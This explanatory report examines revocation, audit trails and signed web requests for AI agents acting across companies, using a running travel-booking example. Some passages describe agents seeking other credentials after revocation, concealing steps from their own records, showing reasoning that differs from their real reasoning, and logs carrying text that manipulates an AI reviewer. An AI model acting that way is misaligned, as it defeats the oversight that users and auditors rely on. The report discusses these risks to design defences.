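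Liu, Yu and Jiang also replayed 500 runs of agent workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework. In 320 cancellations where a shared agent had another source of authority, VERA preserved the agent every time and an ordinary cascade never did. This result follows almost from the definitions, and the researchers used their own workflows. They also found, more informatively, that 31 of 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications contained a component with more than one parent. But those links show how programs pass work around, not how often a sub-agent actually serves two people.

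For 2,000 agents, checking the proof of which agents must stop took less than half a second. But VERA only calculates which agents must stop, and leaves notification to another system. Its rule also doesn't suit every arrangement. For example, if a company requires both a manager and the finance department to approve a purchase, either one's withdrawal should stop it.

If Ana and Ben have separate bookings, the hotel can refuse tokens that name Ana and accept those that name Ben. But Rooms might then finish Ana's booking with Ben's authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call this laundering. They would let work continue only if the system explicitly moves it to another grant that is sufficient without the cancelled one.

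### Revoking a token and stopping the work

Suppose that before Ana cancels, Rooms has put a message in the hotel's queue asking it to confirm a room on hold. The travel agent then acknowledges her cancellation, the server revokes its token and its program exits. From Ana's side everything has stopped. A minute later the hotel's software takes the message from the queue and confirms the room, because it checked the token when the message arrived and doesn't check again. Zhu and Wang use a counterexample of this form to show why the usual signs of a shutdown are not enough:

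| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the task | Work that the agent can still abandon | Sub-agents' work and queued requests |
| Ending the program | That one process | Remote jobs, scheduled jobs and tokens held elsewhere |
| Revoking the token | New requests, once services learn of it | Tokens derived from it and work already accepted |

The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, a protocol through which agents call one another, both treat cancellation as a request. This is reasonable, since a remote service may no longer be able to stop the task, but it means that an acknowledgement is weak evidence that the task has stopped. Revoking a token leaves the agent's program running. The agent may look for other ways to get access, such as the forgotten credentials that NIST warned about, until somebody with control of the machine shuts it down.

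Zhu and Wang propose numbering each period of authority. Revocation retires the current number, and every service then sets up a "fence" that rejects any action relying on the retired number at the moment the action would take effect. The queued booking would fail at this point. The services also report what they accepted before the fence was set up and what they handed to others. The system declares the authority fully withdrawn only if all the reports are in and agree. Otherwise, it reports that some authority is still live or that the status is unknown. A timeout never counts as success, and the system can never confirm that a service has stopped if the service offers no way to query or block it.

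In the researchers' tests, late actions went through when the software only cancelled the task or only retired the number centrally, and failed when it also set up fences. All 17 scripted cases ran on the researchers' own software, with no real hotel or payment company, so it is still unknown whether outside services would implement fences.

Revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. If the agent has booked the room and paid for the train, reversing either is a new action that needs its own permission, and revocation may have removed the agent's permission to cancel the room. Ana must be able to cancel the bookings herself or give an agent a narrow grant to do so. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a specification for agent infrastructure, allows an authorised party to suspend a credential and later restore it, which could help here by giving Ana time to find out what is half finished before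 she decides what to do.

### What the drafts say

AIMS, the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, requires every agent credential to have an expiry time and recommends a short one. In the July version, services MAY subscribe to Shared Signals notices. A service that receives a revocation notice MUST stop using cached tokens and decisions that are no longer valid, and must enforce the change "without undue delay".

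This requirement is weaker than it looks because the draft sets no numeric time limit, so a tester can't determine whether a five-minute delay is undue. A service has to drop cached tokens only once it receives the notice, and subscribing to notices is optional, so a service can avoid the duty by not subscribing. AIMS also accepts both tokens that services check locally and tokens that they check with the issuer, but it doesn't specify when a live check is necessary.

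The expiry rules in Hardt's AAuth draft prevent delays from adding up along a chain, but can still leave an hour's delay. Reece's requirement that a service be able to decide without calling the originating organisation is hard to reconcile with live checks. The people writing standards already know about the gap. The OpenID Foundation told NIST in March 2026 that "weak revocation paths" were among the governance failures behind many of the risks from agents, and NIST had listed revoking agents' keys as an open question a month earlier.

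### Latency, outages, load and privacy

Engineers most often object to live checks because they slow every request. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens* raises this objection to any scheme that puts an online service between the agent and the transaction. The delay matters for software that makes hundreds of calls a second. But an agent driven by a language model often takes seconds to choose its next step, so a check lasting a twentieth of a second before a booking would barely be noticeable.

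The load on the issuer is a better objection, but that load depends heavily on how often services check with it. Suppose an issuer serves 100,000 active agents, each making five calls a second to one service. Checking every call means 500,000 checks a second. If services cache each result for a minute, the issuer handles about 1,700 checks a second. Renewing ten-minute tokens would take about 170 requests a second. Limiting the delay to one minute therefore takes about ten times as many requests as relying on ten-minute tokens, but about 300 times fewer than checking every call.

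The most serious objection to checking with the issuer is that the issuer may be down. The hotel must then either turn away honest customers or risk accepting cancelled tokens. Making the issuer wait until every recipient confirms a revocation doesn't solve this because, as Parakhin points out, a single offline recipient can then block the process or force it to be abandoned. The best reply is to decide in advance which types of action to allow during an outage. The hotel could keep showing prices based on the token's last known status, but refuse non-refundable bookings until the issuer is back.

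Live checks also let the issuer see where Ana's agents go and when. The hotel learns nothing new if its own server issued the token, but an outside issuer, such as an identity company, would get a record of her trip if the hotel checked the token with it on every request. With a status list, the issuer sees only that the hotel downloaded a file covering many people's tokens.

Blackburn and colleagues would also accept a recent signed statement of a credential's status in place of a live check. The agent could collect this statement and present it with the token. The hotel would make no call, which satisfies Reece, and the issuer would not learn which hotel received the statement. This is much like using one-minute tokens, and it still fails if the issuer is down for longer than the statement is valid.

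### A delay that someone can measure

"Without undue delay" could give way to a rule like this, on top of the earlier one that no derived token may outlast its parent:

> An authorization server MUST let a principal revoke a grant with a single request. Once it accepts the request, it MUST NOT issue, renew or exchange any token that depends on the grant. Within 60 seconds, every resource server MUST begin refusing new requests that depend on the grant, including requests that use tokens from other trust domains. A resource server MUST check the grant's current status before an action that is hard to reverse takes effect, and MUST refuse the action if it cannot do so. Revocation MUST NOT end authority that another principal has granted independently. The authorization server MUST tell the principal which resource servers have confirmed the revocation and which have not.

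The 60 seconds begin when the server accepts Ana's request, not when a notice reaches the hotel, so a service that misses the notice gets no extra time. Sixty seconds is long enough for services to reuse answers and short enough to limit a four-agent chain making five calls a second to 300 calls instead of 12,000. An agent could still make forty reservations in eight seconds, so the rule has a separate check for actions that are hard to reverse.

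A tester could set up four agents at different companies, have them make harmless test bookings, revoke the first grant and record the time of the last booking that any service accepts. The test should then be repeated under harder conditions:

- with the issuer disconnected, to see whether non-refundable bookings fail;
- with a booking already waiting in a queue;
- with a second customer using the same sub-agent, whose work should continue;
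- with both customers cancelling at once.

*OpenAgenet* recommends that each verification result include where the status came from, when the service observed it and how fresh it was. A tester who finds a late booking can then tell which service relied on old information.

Getting unrelated companies to exchange status information would be the expensive part. A small hotel could avoid most of that expense by accepting only tokens that last a minute or less and checking with the issuer only for nonrefundable bookings.

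## What would an audit trail record, and who could trust it?

Revoking an agent's authority limits further harm but doesn't establish who caused the harm already done. To find out, someone has to compare records from every company that handled the task, which is difficult with ordinary logs. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a common set of records to make this easier. Mirja Kühlewind works for the telecoms company Ericsson, and Henk Birkholz for Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute.

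Their draft, dated 7 September 2026, is an individual submission, and its field names are placeholders. In July the IETF declined the BoF that Kühlewind had requested in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but an IETF agenda lists one for a later meeting in San Francisco.

### Three agents and the wrong ticket

In the draft's consumer example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user wants a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

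Suppose a user, Ana, asked her travel agent for an economy seat to Lisbon at 200 euros or less, but the ticket, bought through an agency called Fares, cost 640. The airline's ordinary log shows that it sold a business-class ticket through Fares at 10:02. Fares' log shows a call to the airline and a payment, and the travel company's log shows a call to Fares. These entries may all be accurate, but none contains Ana's instruction or the limits that each agent passed to the next. The three companies probably also use different reference numbers for the same trip.

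Kühlewind and Birkholz would fill these gaps with four types of record:

- An interaction record contains a message, such as Ana's instruction, an approval, a refusal or a request from one agent to another.
- A delegation record identifies who gave authority to whom, and with what limits.
- An authorization transition record describes a change in what an agent may do, such as a first grant, an approval for more, a revocation or an expiry.
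- An action record describes what happened at the point where an action took effect, such as the airline's sale of the ticket.

Suppose that Ana's travel agent passed her limits on correctly, so its delegation to Fares covers economy class only, up to 200 euros. Simplified, and with invented fields for the fare, the next two records might look like this:

```
{
  "event_id": "del-2",
  "trace_id": "trip-7f3",
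  "parent_id": "del-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:01:00Z",
  "type": "delegation",
  "delegator": "agent.fares.example",
  "delegatee": "agent.airline.example",
  "scope": ["tickets.buy"],
  "constraints": { "cabin": "any", "max_price_eur": 700 }
}

{
  "event_id": "act-1",
  "trace_id": "trip-7f3",
  "parent_id": "del-2",
  "timestamp": "2026-12-05T10:02:00Z",
  "type": "action",
  "actor": "agent.airline.example",
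  "on_behalf_of": "ana-123",
  "action": { "operation": "issue_ticket", "cabin": "business",
              "refundable": false, "price_eur": 640 }
}
```

The airline's agent stayed within the authority it received. The mistake happened at Fares, whose agent had permission to buy an economy seat but passed on permission to buy a seat in any cabin for up to 700 euros. This breaks the attenuation rule. A service that could verify the earlier limits would have refused the sale, but the audit trail shows the breach only afterwards. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave real-time enforcement out of scope.

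Other combinations of records would place the fault elsewhere:

| What the records contain | Whose agent is at fault |
|---|---|
| Ana's instruction is for economy, but her travel agent's delegation to Fares covers any cabin | The travel company's |
| The delegation to Fares covers economy only, but Fares' delegation to the airline's agent covers any cabin | Fares' |
| Both delegations cover economy only, but the airline's action record shows a business-class ticket | The airline's |
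| Ana approved business class before the sale | Nobody's, unless the request for approval misled her |

The order of events matters in the last of these cases. If Ana approved a 700-euro limit at 10:04, two minutes after the sale, Fares can't use her approval as an excuse. The authorization transition records, read in sequence, show an agent's permissions at any moment. They would also help show whether a booking went through after Ana revoked the agent's authority.

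A complete trail can't make up for a vague instruction, though. The user in the original example asked only for a cheap flight, and cheap fares are often non-cancellable. Booking business class was plainly a mistake, but the user may have no grounds to complain about the cancellation terms.

### One identifier for the whole trip

Every record of Ana's trip has the same `trace_id`, and each record's `parent_id` points to the previous step. Each company copies the trace identifier from the request it receives into its own records and into any request it sends. The identifier is carried in either the access token or a header on the web request, and no central service matches the records. Many software companies already trace requests through their own systems in a similar way. Kühlewind and Birkholz would add the identities, delegations and permissions, and extend the practice across companies.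 This would also make Ana easier to track.

If one company drops the identifier, the trail splits in two. Sweeney (2026), who is building a delegation product for consumers' agents, pointed out in a reply to the proposal that some retail sites have no OAuth server and recognise a customer only by a session cookie. The cookie identifies neither the agent nor the delegation. Sweeney asked for a receipt tied to the content of the action, which would work however the customer logs in.

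The draft also needs to be consistent about whom the token's `sub` claim identifies. Its text puts a human user there, but its sample token puts the agent there and names the user only in a separate audit claim. An auditor who relied on `sub` could look for the wrong party.

### Why an agent shouldn't keep its own record

If Fares' agent misread the economy limit, it would probably copy the misreading into any record it wrote. An agent could also leave a step out of the record to conceal it. Kühlewind and Birkholz treat the agent as untrusted because the auditor needs to examine its behaviour. A separate auditing service observes the agent's messages and calls, turns them into records and signs them with its own key. The airline separately records the request as it arrived, so the auditor can compare the two records.

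"Separate" can mean little in practice. The draft allows the program that runs an agent to also do the recording, though it warns that the two could then collude. It also lets each operator run its own store and send copies of its records to the next agent's store, which requires more trust in the operator than an independent store would. The copies do help Ana, because if the airline holds a copy of Fares' delegation record, Fares can't change the original undetected.

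The draft is inconsistent about who writes action records. In its overview, the agent writes them, but its definitions place the recording at the boundary where the action takes effect. The definitions suit Ana better, because the airline's account of the sale is better evidence than one from the agent under suspicion.

Two companies' records may also contradict each other. Suppose Fares' record limits the delegation to economy class, but the airline's copy has no such limit. Ana still can't tell which company is wrong, but she knows her own travel agent isn't to blame. If Fares signed the delegation when it sent it, the signature would show which company's record is wrong.

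### Is the record authentic, and did it exist at the time?

Even with an independent recorder, someone could tamper with the recording software, or a company could replace a record after a complaint. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer an optional defence against each.

Attestation helps show whether a record is authentic. Its weakest form is a signature, which shows that the holder of a key vouched for the record. In its strongest form, hardware in the recorder's computer measures the running software and signs the measurements. An outside verifier compares them with the values it expects and issues a result that accompanies the record. Ana's auditor could then tell that Fares' record came from an unmodified version of the recording software. If this evidence is unavailable, the record can include a note that it is missing, which may be informative.

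But Fares could discard Saturday's record on Monday and use the same genuine software to produce a new one with Saturday's date. A transparency log guards against this by showing whether a record existed as claimed. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) compares registration in such a log to using a notary. The log checks a signed statement against its admission rules, adds it to a sequence that only grows, and returns a receipt. If Fares registered its record on Saturday, nobody can later deny that the record existed or change its content unnoticed. The auditor has good reason to be suspicious of a record dated Saturday that has no receipt from around that time.

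The log hashes its entries, combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this until a single value, the root, remains. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, which changes if anyone alters even one character. Microsoft's documentation for its signing-transparency service describes how to check a receipt:

1. Hash the entry.
2. Combine the result with the neighbouring hashes listed in the receipt, one after another, to recompute the root.
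3. Verify the log's signature on that root.

For a log of a million entries, the receipt needs only about 20 neighbouring hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The auditor can check the receipt offline, so a log outage doesn't block the check, whereas an outage would block a live revocation query.

A dishonest log operator could show Ana one history and a regulator another. Keeping every receipt consistent with a single sequence is meant to prevent this. Companies worried about a compromised log can also register with several logs and compare them.

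The transparency log is the most settled part of the proposal. Its design became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. The RFC's use cases are limited to software supply chains, so applying the design to agents' records will require another specification.

Neither mechanism shows that a record is true. Fares could run genuine software, register everything promptly and still falsely record that Ana wanted business class. According to the RFC, transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Fares could not change its claim afterwards, and the auditor could compare the claim with the record of Ana's instruction.

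### Logging a record without publishing it

Fares can keep the record of Ana's purchase in its own store and register only a signed hash of it in the log, which keeps what she bought out of the log. In a dispute, Fares gives the record to the auditor, who hashes it again and compares the result with the hash in the log. If the hashes match, this is the record that Fares registered. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future specifications to allow this for conversations and for the data that tools return to an agent.

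If Fares deletes the record, the hash shows only that there was one. If a record is short and predictable, an outsider could hash likely contents, such as every plausible fare on the route, until one matched. Adding a long random value to the record before hashing it prevents this. Even if the log holds only the hash, the registration still reveals when something happened.

### What the trail can't settle

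Kühlewind and Birkholz name three problems that their architecture does not solve. The first is a service that refuses to record what happened. If the airline keeps no action record, Ana has only the other companies' accounts of a sale that took place on the airline's systems. The `parent_id` links may show that a record is missing from the middle of the trail, but not what it contained, and they can't show that the last record is missing. A contract or a regulator could require the airline to keep an action record.

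The second is collusion among all the operators. If the travel company, Fares, the airline and the services that keep their records all agreed on a false story, every signature and receipt could still be valid. A single honest participant makes this much harder, so it would help if Ana kept a signed copy of her own instruction.

The third is the alignment of the model behind the agent, meaning whether it pursues what its user wants. A trail can show that Fares' agent removed the economy limit but can't stop it from doing so again. One trip can't show whether the agent misunderstood the limit or tends to favour expensive tickets, though a pattern across hundreds of trips might at least alert someone.

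### Would the agent's conversation explain the mistake?

Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a more detailed format for recording a single agent's whole session. It includes messages, tool calls and their results, the model's reasoning where available, and events such as permission changes. A signature covers the whole record. In a presentation to the IETF, they argued that existing conversation logs are proprietary and differ between vendors. A common format would let an auditor read records from Fares and the airline with the same software.

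The two proposals complement each other. Kühlewind and Birkholz call the conversation format the main candidate for recording the dialogue between a user and an agent, and their own architecture connects that dialogue to delegations and actions at other companies. The conversation format currently suits programming better than travel, because it has fields for the files an agent changed and the version of the code it was working on, but none for the limits on a purchase.

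Suppose Fares' conversation record shows that the agent received the words "economy only" and then searched every cabin. This narrows the mistake to one step, which helps engineers fix it. The reasoning entry beside that step is weaker evidence. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele warn that an agent's visible reasoning may differ from the reasoning that produced its actions. Some model providers also encrypt the visible reasoning, so an auditor can't read it without the provider's cooperation.

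Long conversation records can also be dangerous to review. A message from another agent may contain text designed to manipulate a language model. If a company later uses an AI system to search the records for misconduct, that text could manipulate the reviewing system as well.

### Who reads the trail, for how long and at whose expense?

The architecture makes stored records available to "an authorized auditor" but doesn't specify whether Ana counts as one, which is odd because the proposal's first example is a customer seeking a refund. The working-group charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz circulated in May 2026 excluded auditing policies and compliance frameworks, so Ana's access would depend on the law or on her contracts with the companies.

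Giving every participant the whole trail would expose Ana's messages to the airline and Fares' commercial arrangements to its competitors. A more sensible design would let Ana see the delegations and actions from her own trip, and encrypt anything more sensitive for an auditor. Her card issuer might be a good auditor for purchases, since card issuers already handle payment disputes. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele also want companies to log who has looked at the records, and on what legal basis.

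Rules differ on how long audit logs must be kept. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele cite six months under the EU's AI Act, 12 months under the payment card industry's security standard, and 30 months under US federal cloud rules, the last 18 in slower storage. They recommend at least 12 months. The AI Act's period applies to high-risk systems, which probably don't include an agent that books holidays.

Six months would be too short for Ana if she booked in December for a flight the following September, because the companies could delete the records in June, before she discovered a problem at the airport. Keeping everything for years would risk theft or misuse of the personal data in the records. A company could reduce this risk by deleting the conversation early and keeping the delegation and action records for longer. But once every copy of the conversation is gone, no one can check it against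 the logged hash.

Kühlewind and Birkholz don't discuss who would pay for an audit trail. Storage is unlikely to be the main expense if companies keep only short records. If a trip produces 50 records of one kilobyte each, a million trips take 50 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Changing existing software, running attested hardware and paying people to investigate disputes would cost far more.

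By default, each company would pay for its own records, so a careless company would have little reason to keep good ones. Ana benefits from the trail but can't buy one after the event. A law or contract could make a company bear the loss if it couldn't produce its records in a dispute. Fares would then have a financial reason to keep them, and no standards body would have to decide how to divide the cost.

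### The minimum record

AIMS, the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, already has a minimum list. The July 2026 text, published through the IETF, requires audit events to record:

- the agent's identifier, and the user or system behind it "when present";
- the resource or tool, the action requested and the decision to allow or refuse it;
- the time and an identifier that links related events;
- any assessment of risk that influenced the decision;
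- any revocation or other corrective step, and its cause.

The logs must be durable and tamper-evident, but each deployment sets its own retention period. The list omits who delegated authority to the agent, what limits applied to that authority and what the service ultimately did, so it would not have solved Ana's problem. The ability to reconstruct the whole chain of delegation and action across companies is recommended (a SHOULD) but not required.

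A participant could ask for this instead:

> For every action that spends money, changes data or passes on authority, the agent's operator and the service that carries out the action MUST each keep a record. The record MUST include the trace identifier and the previous step's record; the time, the agent, and the person or organisation that answers for it; who gave the agent its authority, and the limits in force at that moment; the action requested, the decision and the result; and a hash of the instruction or approval behind the action, if the party received one. Software that the agent cannot alter MUST write and sign the record, and a hash of the record MUST reach a party outside the operator's control within one minute. Both parties MUST keep the record for at least 12 months, and for at least three months after the service ends, and MUST give the principal, on request, the parts that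 concern the principal's own task.

The outside party could be a transparency log or the other company in the transaction. Fares and the airline could exchange their hashes, which is cheaper than using a log but offers no protection if the two collude. The wording leaves out full conversations and the model's reasoning because they expose the most about Ana and help least in establishing who exceeded whose limits. It also leaves out hardware attestation, which a small hotel would struggle to manage, though a regulator might reasonably require it of a bank.

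AIMS is the natural place for the full list of what an audit trail should record, since it already has such a list. Drafts that only define tokens don't govern what companies store, so a participant could propose adding only a field for the trace identifier and a rule that every server copies it unchanged into any token it issues in exchange for another.

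## What does a signed web request say about the person behind a bot?

Ana's travel agent would do much of its work on ordinary web pages, reading room descriptions and comparing prices as she would. The hotel has to guess whether each visitor to its site is a person, a search engine or a program about to fill the booking calendar. Web Bot Auth, the scheme for signed requests in the draft by Meunier and Major, would give the hotel more reliable evidence.

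The scheme's first aim is to let a site recognise a bot it has dealt with before. Linking the bot to a domain name is optional. The scheme also has to work between parties with no earlier contact, so it can't rely on shared passwords or registration at every site. It therefore suits a stranger's agent better than OAuth does, but it gives the hotel much less information.

### One signed request, step by step

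With the key and signature shortened, a request from Ana's travel agent might look like this:

```
GET /lisbon/rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: www.hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.travel.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796461200; expires=1796461260;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6"; tag="web-bot-auth"
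Signature: sig=:YWdlbnQt:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page. The rest comes from this procedure:

1. The travel company publishes its public key in a key directory, a short file at a fixed address on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent chooses which parts to sign. Here they are the hotel's host name (`@authority`), the method (`GET`), the page and the `Signature-Agent` line.
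3. The agent signs those parts with the private key and adds three headers. `Signature-Input` lists the signed parts, the times and the key's fingerprint, `Signature` contains the signature, and `Signature-Agent` points to the directory.
4. The hotel's server fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and finds the key with that fingerprint.
5. The server checks the signature and the expiry time. If both are in order, it can log the visit under the directory's address.
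6. The hotel applies whatever rules it has for that address, such as a speed limit or a ban.

A company that shields many websites from attack, such as Cloudflare, can carry out steps 4 and 5 for all of them.

The agent could have signed less of the request, because apart from the `Signature-Agent` line it had to sign only the host name or the full address. If a signature covers only the host name, anyone who sees it can attach it to any other request to the same hotel until it expires. The recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours.

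This weakens the signature as evidence. On an encrypted connection, mainly the hotel and its contractors see it. If the hotel produced a signed request for forty rooms, the travel company could reply that the hotel had copied the signature from an innocent request. The number of rooms would probably be in the request's body, which the signature doesn't cover unless the agent adds a digest of it. Meunier and Major don't require a digest because most bots only fetch pages. That is reasonable for a search engine, but not for an agent that spends money.

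### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at the travel company's address signed those parts of the request. A request for forty false bookings can also have a valid signature. The request doesn't mention Ana, and the travel company could have signed it without her knowledge. The signature also doesn't show who runs the travel company, since a domain costs a few euros and its owner can abandon it for another. According to Meunier and Major, the scheme is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

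By default, the directory is at a reserved address that only the domain's operator should control. The draft also allows keys at any other web address, which might be one customer's page on a shared host. In that case, even the domain name may not lead to the right party.

Ana's travel agent might also rent a remote browser from another company. Both companies can then sign the request, and the browser company's signature can cover the travel agent's. The hotel can tell that the browser company forwarded a request with the travel agent's signature, but not whether the travel agent authorised the browser company to forward it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to a separate specification.

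### A card with a contact address

The hotel's night manager would want to know whom to phone. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a public file in which an agent's operator describes it. The travel company's might read:

```
{
  "client_id": "https://agent.travel.example/card",
  "client_name": "Travel Agent",
  "client_uri": "https://agent.travel.example/about",
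  "contacts": ["mailto:bots@travel.example"],
  "web_bot_auth": {
    "trigger": "fetcher",
    "rate-expectation": "avg=1rps;max=5rps"
  }
}
```

The `contacts` field is for reliable contact channels, typically email addresses. It is the most useful field for tracing responsibility but, like almost everything else on the card, it is optional. The card has no field for a legal name, and nobody has to check that an email address exists.

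The optional `purpose` field describes what the operator will do with the data it collects. The draft's sample value is "tdm", presumably text and data mining. The field suits a company that gathers pages to train a model, but the operator of an agent that books a room has no obvious value to enter.

The `trigger` field has two values, "fetcher" for requests that a user initiates and "crawler" for autonomous scanning. Ana's search this morning is a fetcher request. If she has asked the agent to check nightly for a cheaper room until she leaves, the right value is less clear, and two honest companies might label the same job differently.

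The card is defined in an individual draft whose June version expires on 12 December 2026. The draft's privacy section contains only the word "TODO" and some advice about access logs.

### A company's crawler and one person's agent

A search company decides which pages its crawler visits and how fast, so a signature that identifies the company identifies more or less the right party. The travel company signs the requests from Ana's agent, but Ana decides what the agent does. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) lists further arrangements, such as bots that act for a group of users or for several constituencies at once, and suggests that "bot vs. human" is an unhelpful distinction.

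Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces a category of "signed agents", whose first members included ChatGPT agent and the remote-browser company Browserbase. Cloudflare created the category because the companies' customers, and not necessarily the companies themselves, use these browsers.

Suppose one of those customers reserves the forty rooms through ChatGPT agent. The signature identifies OpenAI, which could presumably identify the account. The hotel can't, so its only immediate choice is to block all ChatGPT agent users or none. Amazon plans to have each business that runs agents on its AgentCore platform sign with its own key, so that sites can tell those businesses apart. Cloudflare, which is working with Amazon on this, notes that the method still doesn't identify individual users.

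### Should the signature identify Ana?

An early *DRAFT Charter* for the group put end-user authentication out of scope "for now". The approved charter keeps the exclusion but drops "for now". There are good reasons to keep the exclusion.

An agent signs its requests to every site it visits. If the signature identified Ana, any two of those sites could compare records and track her between them, and she couldn't clear the identifier as she can a cookie. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular human exposes personal information and allows tracking, and they suggest keys that represent a role or a company. This is only advice, because they removed the capitalised requirement words from it, according to their change log. An agent with a separate key for each user would therefore still conform. In one of the draft's examples, Alice's agent signs as `agent.alice.example`. Changing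 her keys regularly wouldn't protect her, since the scheme lets sites recognise an address after its keys change.

Consent also requires Ana to take part, and OAuth already has a step for that. Meunier (2025) agreed on the group's mailing list that an OAuth mechanism for tying tokens to keys could also have identified crawlers, but preferred signatures because nobody yet knew which parts of a request a bot would need to sign. Using the OAuth mechanism for crawlers still wouldn't have made consent part of the scheme, because a crawler has no user to ask.

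A signal that identifies the user therefore belongs in OAuth or in the website's own login. If Ana's agent browses the hotel's site while logged in to her account and also signs its requests, the hotel can identify Ana from the session and the travel company from the signature. This largely solves the problem of distinguishing the agent from Ana, but it doesn't show that she approved a particular booking.

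Signing web requests doesn't solve the problem for agents on people's own computers. A company can't safely put its private key on a million laptops, because any owner could extract it. A separate key for each laptop would identify the owner, and sending every request to the company for signing would show the company everything the owner reads. David Schinazi, one of the group's chairs, said in July 2025 that agents on laptops were outside the initial charter, according to the IETF (2025) minutes.

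### Removing a stolen key

If a thief copies the travel company's private key, the company can only delete the matching public key from its directory. Sites keep accepting the stolen key until their saved copies of the directory expire. A copy lasts 24 hours in the draft's sample response, but the draft sets no maximum. Meunier and Major acknowledge that deleting the key this way is not a revocation mechanism and that the company has no way to reach sites sooner.

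They describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes limit how long someone can reuse a copied signed request, but a thief who has the key can sign new ones.

An outage can lengthen the delay. A site that can't reach the directory must not discard its saved keys for that reason, because one company's technical fault would then cancel its keys everywhere. But a thief who also kept the directory offline could go on using the stolen key.

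For routine replacement, the company publishes a new key beside the old one, which it later removes. The sample key is valid for 30 days. Removing a key affects every customer whose agent uses it, so this scheme gives Ana no way to withdraw only her own agent's authority.

Registries, which are published lists of agent cards, could deliver warnings faster. Guerreiro and colleagues propose letting a registry notify sites when it removes an agent. Sites must subscribe separately to receive these notices, which cover the whole agent rather than a single key.

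### Could a few companies decide who may browse?

The main objection to Web Bot Auth is that it could in effect let the companies that protect small sites decide which programs can read a large part of the web. Most small sites won't check signatures themselves. They will leave that to the company that already protects them, which will probably keep a list of bots it trusts. Once the list works well, site owners have little reason to admit bots that aren't on it.

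The people who started the work saw this risk. At the BoF in July 2025, Nottingham, representing Cloudflare, said that cryptographic trust should not add a centralised choke point. Dennis Jackson asked for the risks to be written into the charter, according to the IETF minutes. The *DRAFT Charter* called for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and sites, and said the design "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots.

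That sentence was gone by the time the IETF circulated the text for comment that autumn, as its *WG Review* (2025) shows. In the charter approved on 23 October, available on the IETF page, the group promises to consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". This wording is weaker because a protocol with no central server has no architectural bottleneck, even though every site might still rely on the same two lists. The approved text also omits the draft's first reason for the work, that regulation may require automated systems to be transparent.

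It still includes a promise to address the effects on the web's openness in a document on operations, which was due by August 2026. The charter page lists no draft for that milestone.

The group first met twelve days after the approval, and the IETF (2025) minutes show little agreement. Eric Rescorla argued that anonymous browsing is good and that the group should deal with heavy traffic instead of singling out particular bots. Alissa Cooper doubted that identity is a good proxy for behaviour, and worried more about independent operators with few resources than about commercial ones. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Gillmor feared that the scheme would, overall, create a "fast lane" for well-resourced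 providers. Schinazi acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

Gillmor is a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, according to ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Daniel Kahn Gillmor*, though IETF participants normally speak for themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has also objected, in its own name. It supports protecting sites from overly aggressive bots but calls cryptographic identification "a much more dangerous path". EFF expects sites to use such identification against competitors, dissidents and anyone who hasn't paid, harming researchers, archivists and start-ups.

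Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, add cases in which the bot is scrutinizing the site. A housing site might block a bot that looks for discrimination, or a government site might block one that tracks law enforcement. Rescorla and Barnes propose anonymous credentials instead, which show that a bot belongs to an approved group without identifying the bot. The IETF working group allotted 40 minutes each to this proposal and the signature draft in July 2026 (IETF, 2026), and adopted the signature draft six weeks later.

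There is less on record from operators of small crawlers. One participant whose customers use bots wrote to the mailing list, in *Re: Thank you and follow up*, that a bot won't identify itself "in many legitimate cases". Browser makers don't seem to have published positions. Google makes Chrome, and Major works there, but Google's presentations at the BoF were about its crawlers and its reCAPTCHA anti-abuse service.

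### The reply from Cloudflare and Google

At the November meeting Meunier, who works for Cloudflare, conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said that it was also meant to help bots get fair access. That argument has some merit, because sites already block bots, mostly by network address. Nottingham points out that a small operator on rented servers loses its reputation when its address changes, and may suffer for the behaviour of others who use the same address. A signature would stay with the operator when its address changed.

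The sites also have a real problem. The BBC told the BoF that bots make 23% of requests to bbc.com, and that it wants stable identities so it can enforce licensing terms. EFF fears almost exactly this use of identities. Whether it is an abuse depends on whether you think a publisher should be able to charge programs for pages that people read for free, which a signature format can't settle.

Meunier and Major can respond to concerns about central control by pointing out that their design lets anyone with a web address publish a key without asking permission. Their draft also gives sites no grounds for treating unsigned visitors differently. Cloudflare adds that anyone may write a registry, and hopes for "an open ecosystem of curators".

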